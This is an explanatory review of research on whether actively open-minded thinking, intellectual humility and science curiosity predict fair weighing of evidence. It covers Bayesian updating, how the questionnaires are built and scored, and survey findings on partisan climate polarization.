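# Actively open-minded thinking, intellectual humility and science curiosity as predictors of unbiased judgment

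## What counts as biased judgment, and how it differs from disagreement

People with strong opinions often have to decide disputes about facts. An official who distrusts nuclear power may have to assess a reactor's safety record, and a voter with firm views on climate policy may have to judge a debate between two AI systems that argue for opposite answers to a question about warming. Psychologists have proposed several traits that might predict whether such people will weigh the evidence fairly, which they measure with questionnaires.

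Actively open-minded thinking, the psychologist Jonathan Baron's standard for good thinking, means looking for evidence against what one favours and being only as confident as that search justifies. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's knowledge has gaps and one's beliefs may be wrong. Science curiosity is the motivation to seek out and consume scientific information for personal pleasure.

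Studies of these traits conflict, partly because researchers mean different things by fair judgment. Dolan (2022), in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, reported that humble people favoured their own political side less in their thinking. McMurtrie, Philipp and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, found that humble people expressed less hostility toward political opponents. These are different results, because a person can detest the other party and still interpret its evidence correctly, or feel warmly toward it without ever reading its evidence.

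### Four outcomes that studies use

The usual survey measure of polarization is the opinion gap, the difference between what two political groups believe about a factual question. For example, researchers ask Democrats and Republicans whether human activity is warming the climate, and compare their answers. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, note that these gaps tend to be widest among people with more education, numerical skill or scientific knowledge, on subjects that include climate change, vaccines and fracking. That pattern led many researchers to suspect that able people use their ability to defend their side. But an opinion gap shows only that two groups disagree, and how the disagreement varies with education or a trait score. It doesn't show which group is mistaken, or whether anyone treated evidence unfairly. A narrow gap doesn't show fairness either, since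 two groups can agree and both be wrong.

Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing political group, as distinct from disagreement with it. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the *Election 2024 Report*, which covers attitudes after that year's US election, Democrats rated other Democrats 75.9 on average, while Republicans rated Democrats 30.3. Researchers also ask people whether opponents are honest or intelligent, or how they would feel if their child married one. According to McMurtrie and colleagues, two-thirds of studies of political polarization never define the term, and many leave it unclear whether the term refers to hostility or disagreement.

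Hostility might distort judgment, but researchers have to show that separately. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood ran five experiments with 12,341 participants in the United States and reduced affective polarization by the equivalent of three decades of change. They found no evidence of an effect on many political outcomes, including how people reacted to information about their own representatives in Congress. Researchers at the University of Bergen later found that in other countries, though not in the United States, lowering hostility made people more tolerant of opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. Tolerance is valuable, but it is different from weighing evidence well.

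Myside bias comes closer to what most people mean by unfairness. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) uses the term for favouring one's own prior opinions when evaluating evidence, producing it or testing a hypothesis. Experimenters typically detect it by keeping the material constant and changing only which side it helps. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) defines partisan bias in these terms, as judging identical information more favourably when it supports one's own side.

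One example is an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, which Tappin and colleagues describe. Kahan gave everyone the same short reasoning test, then told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it and told others that climate sceptics score higher. People on the political left rated the test as more valid when they heard that those who accept climate change did better, and people on the right rated it as more valid when they heard that sceptics did.

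Such ratings can show that people treat the same material unequally, but they are a less reliable guide to what people end up believing. In a study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other participants of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Yet they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Someone who saw only their ratings would have concluded that they had resisted the evidence.

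Measuring accuracy requires questions with answers that can be checked, such as whether a forecast came true or whether a claim about unemployment was correct. Researchers can then score people on how often they are right and on calibration, the match between how confident they are and how often they are right. These scores matter most when choosing someone to judge factual disputes, but they don't show how that person reached an answer. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that a fair process and a correct belief don't always occur together. People become more convinced of climate change on unusually warm days, whatever they believed before, and a conspiracy video about climate changed the views of both liberals and conservatives. In both cases people took in new information even-handedly, but the information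 was poor.

Partisans can also score well by luck when the truth happens to suit their party, so a good test balances its questions. For their own experiments, Tappin and colleagues chose 16 political statements from fact-checking websites. Eight would favour each party if true, and they chose each set of eight so that four were true and four were false.

### Fair updating and lasting disagreement

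Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a standard for how far new evidence should move a belief. The calculation is easiest in odds. A belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a claim, and a belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

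odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether a factory contaminated a town's well. Ana thinks it 80% likely and Ben 20%. A water test then gives a result that is three times as likely if the factory is to blame as if it isn't. Ana's odds go from 4 to 1 up to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Ben's go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Both have given the test the weight it deserves, but they are still 49 percentage points apart, and Ben still thinks the factory probably isn't to blame.

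Further evidence would bring them closer together. After a second independent result of the same strength, Ana would be at 97% and Ben at 69%, and after a third, at 99% and 87%. But a study that asks for people's opinions after showing them one article captures only the first step. A single result can even widen the gap. If Ana had started at 50% and Ben at 5%, the same water test would have moved them to 75% and 14%, widening the gap from 45 points to 61. So a gap that remains or grows after people see the same evidence doesn't prove that any of them reasoned badly.

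Carl also starts at 20%, reads the same test result, and stays at 20%. He has given the evidence a likelihood ratio of one, which means no weight. Bias could explain this, but Carl may instead have already seen the evidence, a possibility Kahan raises in an essay on measuring motivated reasoning. If his 20% already took the water test into account, he would be wrong to count it twice. People who join a study on global warming or the death penalty have often heard the arguments for years, so they may not be at fault for keeping their views. Carl might also have good reasons to distrust the laboratory.

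To call Carl biased, then, a researcher has to know how much weight the evidence deserved. Tappin and colleagues set that weight themselves. Their 501 American participants rated how likely each of the 16 political statements was to be true, and after each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE. They knew that this signal was right two times out of three, which gives it a likelihood ratio of two. Later they rated every statement again. In the paper's worked example, a participant called Jane starts at 60% and sees TRUE, so she should move to 75%. If she answers 80%, she has gone five points too far. A politically biased participant would move too far after signals that favour their own party, or not far enough after signals that favour the other. The known error rate makes the measurement precise but less realistic, since political information outside a laboratory seldom comes with one.

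### Standard deviation, correlation and interaction

Most research on these traits has no such benchmark. Researchers instead look for patterns across many people and report them with a few standard statistics.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. For *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) recruited Americans to judge arguments about warming. In an earlier version of the paper, one group had an average age of 45.3 years, with a standard deviation of 16.9. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, which here would mean between the ages of 28 and 62. Standard deviations also make it possible to compare results measured on different scales. On any bell-shaped scale, a person who moves up from the average by 0.2 standard deviations ends up above about 58%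 of the group, and one who moves up by a full standard deviation ends up above about 84%.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means there is no such relation. In the two main studies by Bago and colleagues, party preference and belief about climate change correlated at 0.34 and 0.44. At 0.34, someone one standard deviation more Republican than average is expected to be about a third of a standard deviation more doubtful about climate change. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 61% of people in the more Republican half would also be in the more doubtful half, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. A correlation of 0.20 would give 56%. Correlations of this size can matter across thousands of people, but they are a poor basis for predicting what one person will do, and they do not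 show what causes what.

An interaction is a result in which the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. If Democrats and Republicans differ by 20 points among people with low scores on some trait, and by 40 points among people with high scores, then party and trait interact. This does not prove that the trait makes people more biased. In the experiment with TRUE and FALSE signals, Tappin and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have wrong answers that come quickly to mind. High scorers changed their beliefs more than low scorers did in response to signals that favoured their party, and less in response to signals that did not. The interaction was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large, and without a benchmark it would have looked like greater partisanship among high scorers. But high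 scorers were closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes on both kinds of signal. Low scorers had changed their beliefs too little after favourable signals and too much after unfavourable ones.

### Prior belief and political motive

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as the tendency to arrive at the conclusions one wants. When Republicans and Democrats rate the same evidence differently, it may be because each group wants its own party to be right. But the two groups also differ in what they already believe about the issue, and prior belief can affect how much weight evidence deserves. Bago and colleagues give the example of a stranger who says that aliens abducted him. It is reasonable to conclude that the stranger is unreliable, because that is far more likely than everything one knows about aliens being wrong. A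 person who sincerely doubts climate change may discount a climate study in the same way, without thinking about party.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that this problem undermines the two most common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods as reaching a conclusion that either suits the participant's politics or doesn't, as Kahan did with the reasoning test. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or an unfriendly party. Both designs vary more than the political motive. When Republicans hear that climate sceptics are the better reasoners, the finding favours their party, but it may also fit what they already believe about climate science. Random assignment cannot separate these two effects, because they change together.

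For this reason, researchers have to ask people what they believe about the specific issue rather than infer it from their party. Bago and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said that human activity contributes to global warming at least to some degree, while 8% of moderate Democrats said it does not. In their own two studies, they asked about party and climate belief separately, at the end of the first study and at the start of the second. Participants rated their agreement with six arguments, three for human-caused climate change and three against, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some could take as long as they liked, but others had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which made it hard to reflect.

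Time to think made climate doubters agree more with the sceptical arguments, by 13 points in one study and 10 in the other. It made climate believers, including Republicans who accepted climate change, agree less, by 8 or 9 points overall. Once the analysis included prior belief, party did not significantly change the effect of thinking. Party still had a direct effect on the ratings beyond that of prior belief, clear in one study and borderline in the other. Thinking had no significant effect on agreement with the arguments for climate change, which none of the competing theories had predicted.

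Kahan would dispute the conclusion that prior belief is the real cause, arguing that a person's political leanings shape both the prior belief and the weight given to new evidence, so the two are correlated without either causing the other. If that is right, a researcher who adjusts for prior belief may be removing part of the political effect. Bago and colleagues accept that party affiliation may have shaped people's beliefs long before the experiment. Researchers therefore need to measure prior belief before they can blame political motive, but measuring it can't rule that motive out. The difference matters in practice because, as Druckman and McGrath observe, a more credible source can persuade a person who distrusts the original one, whereas a person who wants a particular answer needs a change of motive.

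Some newer studies do separate the two, and their results suggest a larger role for politics. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people for the median of their beliefs about a political fact, the number they thought as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true number was higher or lower than their answer. Because they considered both equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about whether its source was honest. They still tended to trust messages that suited their politics, on topics such as immigration, crime and gun laws. In a study of the 2016 US presidential election reported by PsyPost, most Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win gave no extra weight to polls that matched their expectation. People were most likely to change their minds when a poll pointed to the result they wanted. *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*,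 a review of the field by Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024), concludes that favouritism toward one's own political group is robust.

Biased judgment may also depend on what people are doing. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) tested for bias by changing the order of information, which makes no difference under Bayes' rule, just as multiplying the odds by three and then two gives the same result as multiplying by two and then three. They showed people real ballot propositions, with party endorsements either before or after the arguments. The order had no detectable effect, so they found no sign that knowing a party's position affected how people read the arguments. In a second experiment, they assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing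 for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference rose to nearly 12% when people knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari found few differences by party, strength of party attachment or prior belief, and they tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than the person.

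## The questionnaires: what each trait means and how it is scored

Findings about these three traits depend a good deal on how the questionnaires are worded and scored. A small change in wording halved one correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief, and two scales of intellectual humility can measure quite different behaviour.

### Actively open-minded thinking

Baron set out his standard of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in 1985, and AOT questionnaires mostly measure whether people accept it. Baron and Streicher's *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* includes an 11-item version with statements such as "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong". Respondents don't have to claim that they do this themselves. That probably makes the questions easier to answer honestly, but someone can sincerely agree with the statement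 without ever looking for contrary evidence.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale of actively open-minded thinking in 1997. Its items covered reflecting before deciding, considering contrary evidence and tolerating uncertainty. The two researchers also borrowed items from older questionnaires on dogmatism, rigid thinking and openness to experience. According to Stanovich and Toplak's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), the group added nine items in 1999 about how closely people identify with their beliefs, and by 2007 the scale had 41 items.

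Some of the borrowed items had political or religious content. People lost points if they agreed that religious authorities should guide moral decisions. The scale had no matching item about secular authorities, and Stanovich and Toplak ask whether it is more closed-minded to consult a theologian than a university bioethicist. People gained points for agreeing that other societies' ideas of right and wrong may be right for them, a view that Stanovich and Toplak associate with one part of the political left. When Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman analysed the 41-item scale, they found four clusters of items and labelled one "liberalism". Stanovich's group had dropped items of this type from a 30-item version published in 2016.

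Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item scale. People answer each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral option. If a statement describes closed-minded thinking, researchers reverse its score by subtracting the answer from 7. Someone who agrees moderately with an item such as "A person should always consider new information" answers 5 and gets 5 points. Someone who disagrees moderately with "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" answers 2 and gets 7 − 2 = 5 points. Reversing also reduces the distortion from people who agree with everything. A person who answers 6 to both statements gets 6 points for the first and 1 for the second, for an average of 3.5, the middle of the scale.

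Stanovich and Toplak put the scale's reliability at 0.84. They use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. For items with similar spreads, it depends on the number of items and on the average correlation between them:

alpha = (number of items × average correlation) / (1 + (number of items − 1) × average correlation)

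The estimate of 0.84 comes from 12 of the 13 items, as they appeared in the 2016 version. Stanovich and Toplak later reworded several of them, so the figure is only a projection for the new scale. An alpha of 0.84 for 12 items implies an average correlation of about 0.30 between any two of them. One answer reveals little about a person, but a dozen together give a fairly stable score. Eight items of the same quality would have an alpha of 0.77, and four would have 0.63. Alpha measures only consistency, so a scale with a high alpha can still measure the wrong thing.

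A higher score isn't always better. Stanovich and Toplak point out that a person who reflected as much as possible might never reach a decision, and that someone who changed their beliefs too easily would be unstable. They treat high scores as good because they think most people reflect too little and hold their beliefs too rigidly.

Baron and Streicher tested whether people apply the standard equally to different kinds of thinking. In four studies of 108 to 166 participants each, they described decisions and asked whether the person deciding should look for drawbacks in the favoured option. The examples included a scientist about to publish the cause of a disease and a shopper who had found a suitable birthday gift. Participants reasonably saw more need for caution in the scientist's case. Those who favoured more caution than others did so across the examples. But general AOT scores predicted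 these answers inconsistently. In the first study, they predicted answers less well for decisions where people saw little need for caution, and in the second that pattern almost reversed.

### The problem with the word "belief"

Stanovich and Toplak became suspicious of their own scale when other researchers reported surprisingly strong negative links between AOT and religion. In more than a dozen of their own studies, the correlation between AOT and religiosity had usually been between −0.25 and −0.40. Piazza and Landy found −0.58 with self-reported religiosity and −0.70 with the view that morality is based on divine authority. Two other teams reported −0.61 and −0.67 with measures of religiosity and religious fundamentalism.

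All three teams used short scales, and about half or more of the items on each were about revising one's beliefs. In Piazza and Landy's scale, five of the seven items (71%) were of this kind, compared with 24% to 30% of the items in the longer scales that Stanovich's group used. One such item reads "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with your established beliefs", and people score higher by disagreeing with it.

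The item doesn't specify which beliefs it means. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that a religious person may think of faith in God, while a secular person thinks of something trivial, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coke, so both can answer honestly and still be answering different questions. Secular people might agree less readily that beliefs should change in response to evidence if the item named their vote against Donald Trump in 2020. Stanovich and Toplak add that everyone who wrote the items was secular, and that they would have noticed the problem sooner if the correlations had gone the other way.

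They tested the idea in 2019. In their existing data, the belief-revision items correlated more strongly than the other items with religiosity and political ideology, but no more strongly with superstition or belief in conspiracy theories. They then ran an experiment in which the word "belief" affected highly religious people differently from others. The word inflated the correlation between AOT and religiosity and, to a lesser extent, the correlation between AOT and ideology.

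In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 539 Americans to an eight-item scale about "beliefs" or a version of it about "opinions". On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score was 57 with "beliefs" and 66 with "opinions". The share of people at or below the midpoint, which indicates resistance to evidence, was 43% with "beliefs" and 20% with "opinions". The table shows how each version correlated with the study's other measures.

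| Measure | "Beliefs" version | "Opinions" version |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| Traditional moral values | −0.37 | −0.17 |
| Conservative opinions | −0.55 | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy beliefs | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Paranormal beliefs | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Pro-science beliefs | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The correlations with religion and traditional values fell by about half, while those with conspiracy and paranormal beliefs did not fall and may have grown. About 220 people in each group completed the religion questions, so chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for religious belief only about once in a hundred times. This is good evidence that the "beliefs" version partly measured religion.

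But −0.20 may not be the true figure, because Pennycook and colleagues changed more than the one word. For example, they replaced "No one can talk me out of something I know is right" with a statement that it is possible to change one's mind. They also acknowledge that people may simply be more willing to give up opinions, which can be matters of taste, than beliefs about what is true. If so, the "opinions" version avoids some of the harder cases.

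Unreliable scales make correlations look weaker than they are, so researchers sometimes correct them by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.7, an observed correlation of −0.70 between religiosity and open-minded thinking would become −0.70 / √(0.7 × 0.7) = −1, while one of −0.25 would become only −0.36. Stanovich and Toplak warn that with a corrected correlation of −1, psychologists would be telling people that being religious and being closed-minded are practically the same thing.

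Rewording hasn't eliminated the link with religiosity and ideology. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak gave the 13-item scale to about 680 people, and scores correlated −0.33 with religiosity and 0.36 with liberal ideology. Other items may still favour secular liberals, or secular liberals may in fact be more open-minded on average. One result suggests that the scale measures more than liberalism. Liberals scored higher than conservatives on left-wing authoritarianism (a correlation of 0.32), but people with higher AOT scores tended to score lower on it (−0.20), as they did on right-wing authoritarianism (−0.47).

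In Quillette's *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021), Stanovich drew a broader conclusion from the episode, writing that people have no general tendency to revise their beliefs, because whether they revise one depends on which belief it is. If he is right, generic questions can't show how someone will treat evidence on an issue they care about. That would help explain why AOT scores predict many reasoning errors but mostly don't predict myside bias.

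### Intellectual humility

Psychologists began studying intellectual humility in earnest only in the 2010s, and several groups developed definitions and scales at the same time. Krumrei-Mancuso (2025), in *Intellectual Humility*, counts more than a dozen measures, most of them self-report. Nearly all the definitions include an awareness that one can be wrong. Researchers disagree about what else to include, especially how a person treats others.

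Mark Leary and colleagues published a short scale in 2017 based on a narrow definition of intellectual humility. According to Bowes (2019), in *Expanding the Nomological Network of Intellectual Humility*, they wanted to measure how people privately assess their own beliefs, separately from behaviour such as disagreeing respectfully. A typical item is "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence". The scale doesn't measure only this private assessment, though, since another item is "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own".

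Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse defined intellectual humility more broadly in their 2016 Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, which has 22 items in four groups. Five items concern willingness to revise important views, and six concern overconfidence, including the reverse-scored "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas". Six more concern respect for people with different opinions, and five concern whether people take disagreement personally, including a reverse-scored statement about feeling small when others disagree. McElroy and colleagues had gone further in 2014, treating humility as essentially a matter of relationships, a trait that helps others predict how a person will treat them.

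These choices affect the results. In the studies that Bowes reviews, agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and forgiveness, has small to moderate correlations with Leary's scale but medium to large ones with scales that emphasize relationships. Similarly, if a scale includes respect for people who disagree, part of its correlation with low hostility toward political opponents comes from overlap between the two measures.

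People with the same total score can also differ in the kind of humility they have. On the 22-item scale, someone who is polite to opponents but certain of being right could get the same total as someone who seriously doubts their own views but treats opponents with contempt. Only the second person recognises that they might be wrong, which is the part of humility that most researchers agree on. Krumrei-Mancuso advises researchers to report a separate score for each group of items when a scale covers more than one dimension.

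Humility scales may share the wording problem of the older AOT scales. One of Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's items is "I am open to revising my important beliefs in the face of new information". A religious person could easily take "important beliefs" to mean their faith.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking about a single topic. One scale asks whether people recognise that their views about gun control rest on limited evidence. Other questionnaires ask about one occasion, such as whether people looked for reasons why they might be wrong during a recent argument. Krumrei-Mancuso cites a study of daily life in which the same person's humility could vary more between situations than average humility varied between people. A general score therefore leaves out much of what matters in a particular dispute.

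One weakness of topic-specific questions is that the accurate answer depends on how much a person knows. A criminologist who has studied gun laws for 20 years could truthfully deny that their views rest on limited evidence, and would get a low humility score. Someone who had read a single article could get a high score by admitting that their evidence is limited. Without a separate test of knowledge, researchers can't tell whether a low score reflects arrogance or expertise.

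### Whether people can report their own humility

People who overrate their own minds may also overrate their humility, while humble people may be more aware of their lapses and rate themselves lower. If both tendencies were strong, self-reports of humility would be useless or even misleading, so researchers have compared these self-reports with other evidence.

Researchers can check self-ratings of intellectual humility against ratings by people who know the respondent. The two have small to moderate positive correlations, so self-ratings aren't arbitrary. Peers are better placed to judge the social side of humility than the private side, because they can see whether someone interrupts or admits mistakes but can't observe private doubts.

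People who tend to present themselves favourably also report more intellectual humility, so scores may partly reflect a wish to look good. In a sample of 573 people, Bowes found that intellectual humility still predicted related traits and thinking styles after accounting for that wish, and also after accounting for agreeableness, general humility and intelligence. The wish to look good therefore can't explain all of the scale's correlations, at least when respondents have nothing to gain. Someone who wanted to pass a selection test could easily exaggerate.

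Stronger evidence would come from behaviour. In the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, people say how familiar they are with a list of names and events, some of which are invented, such as the "Mississippi Purchase". In the studies that Bowes reviews, people who reported more humility were better at telling real items from invented ones. They were no more likely than others to claim familiarity with everything, and in some studies less likely. Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues found in 2019 that humble people also estimated their own performance on intelligence tasks more accurately.

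Bowes, however, found little consistent evidence that people low in humility overestimate their abilities more than others do. Krumrei-Mancuso also cites a 2023 paper by Costello and colleagues, whose title reports that humility questionnaires fail to predict metacognitive skill. That skill includes telling when one's own answers are likely to be right, which is close to what the questionnaires are supposed to measure. On this evidence, a high score shows that a person thinks of themselves as humble and probably behaves that way to some extent, but it is weak evidence that they know when they are wrong.

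Researchers have also tried to measure humility without asking about it. In one task, children try to answer questions correctly, and experimenters count how often they pass a question to someone who knows more. This is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but a child might also pass a question on because of shyness or boredom. People may also behave unusually well when they know someone is watching. By 2022 no one had checked a behavioural task of humility as thoroughly as psychologists routinely check questionnaires. A simpler improvement is to ask people about a specific recent disagreement, which gives them a memory to consult and reduces the usual bias in their answers.

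### Science curiosity

It's also hard to learn much by asking people whether they are curious about science. About four in five Americans say they are interested in new scientific discoveries, but it isn't clear how many of them mean it. Earlier questionnaires used statements such as "I find it boring to hear about new ideas", and Kahan argues that such statements lead people to exaggerate their good qualities.

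Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Interest in Science*, designed the Science Curiosity Scale to avoid this problem. They told 2,267 American adults nothing about curiosity and presented the questions as a marketing survey. The survey had seven parts, which covered:

- how closely people follow news on various topics
- what they had done for leisure in the past year
- which kinds of books they had read
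- what they talk about with friends, family and colleagues
- which news stories they share on social media
- which of four sets of news stories they would like to read from
- how interested they are in various topics

Science was only one topic among many, alongside sports, religion, crime and celebrities. Respondents had no particular reason to exaggerate their interest in it.

The choice of news stories was the only part in which researchers observed behavior instead of relying on self-reports. People chose between sets of stories about science, sports, entertainment and business, knowing that they would have to read one and answer questions about it. Landrum and colleagues reasoned that someone who took on this work for a science story was probably interested in science, so they checked the self-reports against the choice. People who reported more interest in science were more likely to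 pick the science stories and to say that they had read a science book or attended a science lecture.

To combine the answers, Landrum and colleagues used item response theory, a method that gives items different weights according to how much they reveal. Telling a survey that one is interested in science takes little curiosity, whereas going to a public lecture on it takes more. For a yes-or-no item, the model they used gives the probability of a "yes" as:

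probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's curiosity, b is the level of curiosity at which half of people would answer "yes", and a measures how sharply the item separates people above that level from people below it. Suppose that for the item about attending a lecture, b is one standard deviation above average and a is 1.5. A person of average curiosity would have an 18% chance of having attended one, and a person two standard deviations above average would have an 82% chance. The computer estimates a and b for every item from the whole sample, then finds the level of curiosity that best fits each person's answers.

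The resulting scale had a reliability of at least 0.80 at every level of curiosity. The Cognitive Reflection Test, by contrast, distinguishes well among high scorers but provides little information about people who score below average.

Landrum and colleagues then showed participants a ten-minute clip from *Your Inner Fish*, a documentary about evolution. Half of the participants could turn it off whenever they liked, and all could ask for a free link to the full episode. People with high curiosity scores found the clip more interesting, watched more of it and were more likely to ask for the link. The curiosity score predicted this engagement better than a test of science comprehension did.

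This is better validation than most curiosity scales have, and it involves real behaviour. But it shows only that the scale identifies people who enjoy science. People who watch a documentary to the end may not treat evidence fairly, and most people who saw this clip had no reason to resist learning about the evolution of colour vision. *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing* acknowledges earlier research that cast doubt on whether curiosity is a measurable trait. It is also unclear whether the scale measures curiosity about science specifically or curiosity in general.

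The disguise makes the scale long because respondents answer dozens of questions that don't count towards the score. Most parts of the survey contain about ten items, only one or two of which concern science. *Reducing the administrative demands of the science curiosity scale* offers two shorter versions, tested in three nationally representative surveys. In the first version, researchers give each person a random subset of the items, and in the second, everyone answers the same four core items. With fewer questions about other topics, however, respondents may more easily guess what the survey is about.

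### How far the traits overlap

The AOT and humility questionnaires have much in common. In one AOT item, respondents judge whether people should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information. In a similar humility item, respondents report whether they reconsider their own opinions when they see new evidence. The main difference is that the AOT item is about what people in general should do and the humility item is about what the respondent does. Krumrei-Mancuso describes the traits as neighbouring but distinct, since a person can consider other views fairly without thinking about the limits of their own knowledge.

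Both traits also resemble need for cognition, which psychologists define as the willingness to think hard and enjoyment of it. Stanovich and Toplak removed items from their AOT scale because they fitted need for cognition better, including one about enjoying "mind-twister" puzzles. Humility correlates moderately and positively with need for cognition in the studies that Bowes reviews. Researchers try to measure the traits separately because someone who enjoys thinking may spend that effort defending what they already believe.

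AOT scores overlap modestly with cognitive ability. Pennycook and colleagues found that they correlated with performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test at 0.27 with the "beliefs" wording and 0.19 with the "opinions" wording. They cite a review that classed correlations of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in this kind of research as relatively small, medium and large. The test was very hard for their sample, 70% of whom got none of the three questions right, and this probably lowered the correlations. The 30-item AOT scale correlated with all 20 subtests in the battery of rational-thinking tests that Stanovich and colleagues published in 2016. It helped predict performance on 17 of them even after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability.

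Results for intellectual humility are mixed. One study found a moderate positive correlation with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but another found no significant correlation with general intelligence. A third found a weak positive correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test.

Using only the self-reported interest items, Landrum and colleagues reported that science curiosity correlated weakly with science comprehension (0.26) and education (0.21). Many people therefore enjoy science without understanding it especially well, or the reverse.

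## Surveys: whether open-minded and humble people are less polarized

If people with high AOT scores weigh evidence more fairly, Democrats and Republicans who score high might agree with each other more than those who score low. To test this in surveys, researchers give a large sample an AOT questionnaire, ask about party or ideology, and ask whether each person accepts a disputed factual claim. Then they check whether the opinion gap between the parties changes with AOT scores. Kahan's survey research on science curiosity uses the same design.

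The gap could narrow, stay the same or widen. In the table's invented results, 60% of low-scoring Democrats and 30% of low-scoring Republicans accept a claim, a gap of 30 points.

| Pattern | High-scoring Democrats | High-scoring Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap narrows | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Gap stays the same | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| Gap widens, only Democrats differ | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
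| Gap widens, parties move apart | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

Researchers usually fit one equation to the answers, with party coded as 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans:

acceptance = a + b × party + c × trait + d × party × trait

Here c is the difference the trait makes among Republicans, and c + d is the difference it makes among Democrats. The interaction is d, the change in the gap. If low scorers count as 0 and high scorers as 1, d is 20 points in each of the last two rows, so researchers can't distinguish them by a significant interaction alone. They also have to look at c, which is zero when only Democrats differ and −10 when the parties move apart. Open-minded Republicans are further from the Democratic view than other Republicans are only in the last row.

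### A wider gap on climate change

Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported a widening gap in *A note on the perverse effects of actively open-minded thinking on climate-change polarization* (2016). They used a nationally representative sample of 1,600 Americans and a seven-item AOT scale. Hansen (2016) explains in *Perversions of open-minded thinking on climate change* that people counted as accepting human-caused climate change only if they said that there is solid evidence of warming and that human activity is the main cause.

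Among people on the left, acceptance of climate change rose with AOT scores. Among people on the right it fell slightly, but Pennycook and colleagues describe that decline as statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the gap between left and right widened mainly because acceptance rose on the left.

Kahan and Corbin tested the idea that conservatives dispute climate science because they are more closed-minded. If so, open-minded conservatives should accept climate change more readily than other conservatives. Kahan and Corbin's simplest explanation for their result was that the idea is wrong. They also suggested that people who think more carefully may become better at bringing their opinions into line with their group's. This would fit a 2012 study by Kahan and colleagues, in which science literacy and numeracy correlated with concern about climate change at 0.08 among liberals and −0.12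 among conservatives. Kahan and Corbin also allowed that the questionnaire might not measure real open-mindedness, since open-minded people should resist myside bias and converge in their opinions.

Hansen, who doubts the scientific consensus on climate change, objects that Kahan and Corbin never considered that open-minded conservatives may have looked closely at the evidence and found it unconvincing. The survey can't rule this out, because it recorded people's conclusions and not how they reached them. But open-minded liberals accept climate change more than other liberals do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if looking closely at the evidence led people to doubt it.

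### Baron's reply

In *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, Baron (2017) objected that using one's reasoning to defend a favoured position contradicts the definition of AOT. He also disputed the suggestion that AOT scores correlate with some other trait that increases polarization, and the possibility that AOT is not a general trait, so that conservatives who are open-minded about other things don't apply the same standard to global warming. That possibility is easy to imagine, since the questionnaires mostly measure whether people endorse a standard.

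He thought it more plausible that part of the result came from a floor effect, a statistical artifact that can arise when one group's answers are close to the lowest possible value. Suppose a high AOT score doubles the odds of accepting climate change in both parties. If half of low-scoring Democrats accept it, doubling their odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 raises acceptance from 50% to 67%. If only 10% of low-scoring Republicans accept it, doubling their odds raises acceptance to just 18%. The gap between the parties grows from 40 to 49 percentage points, even though the odds doubled in both.

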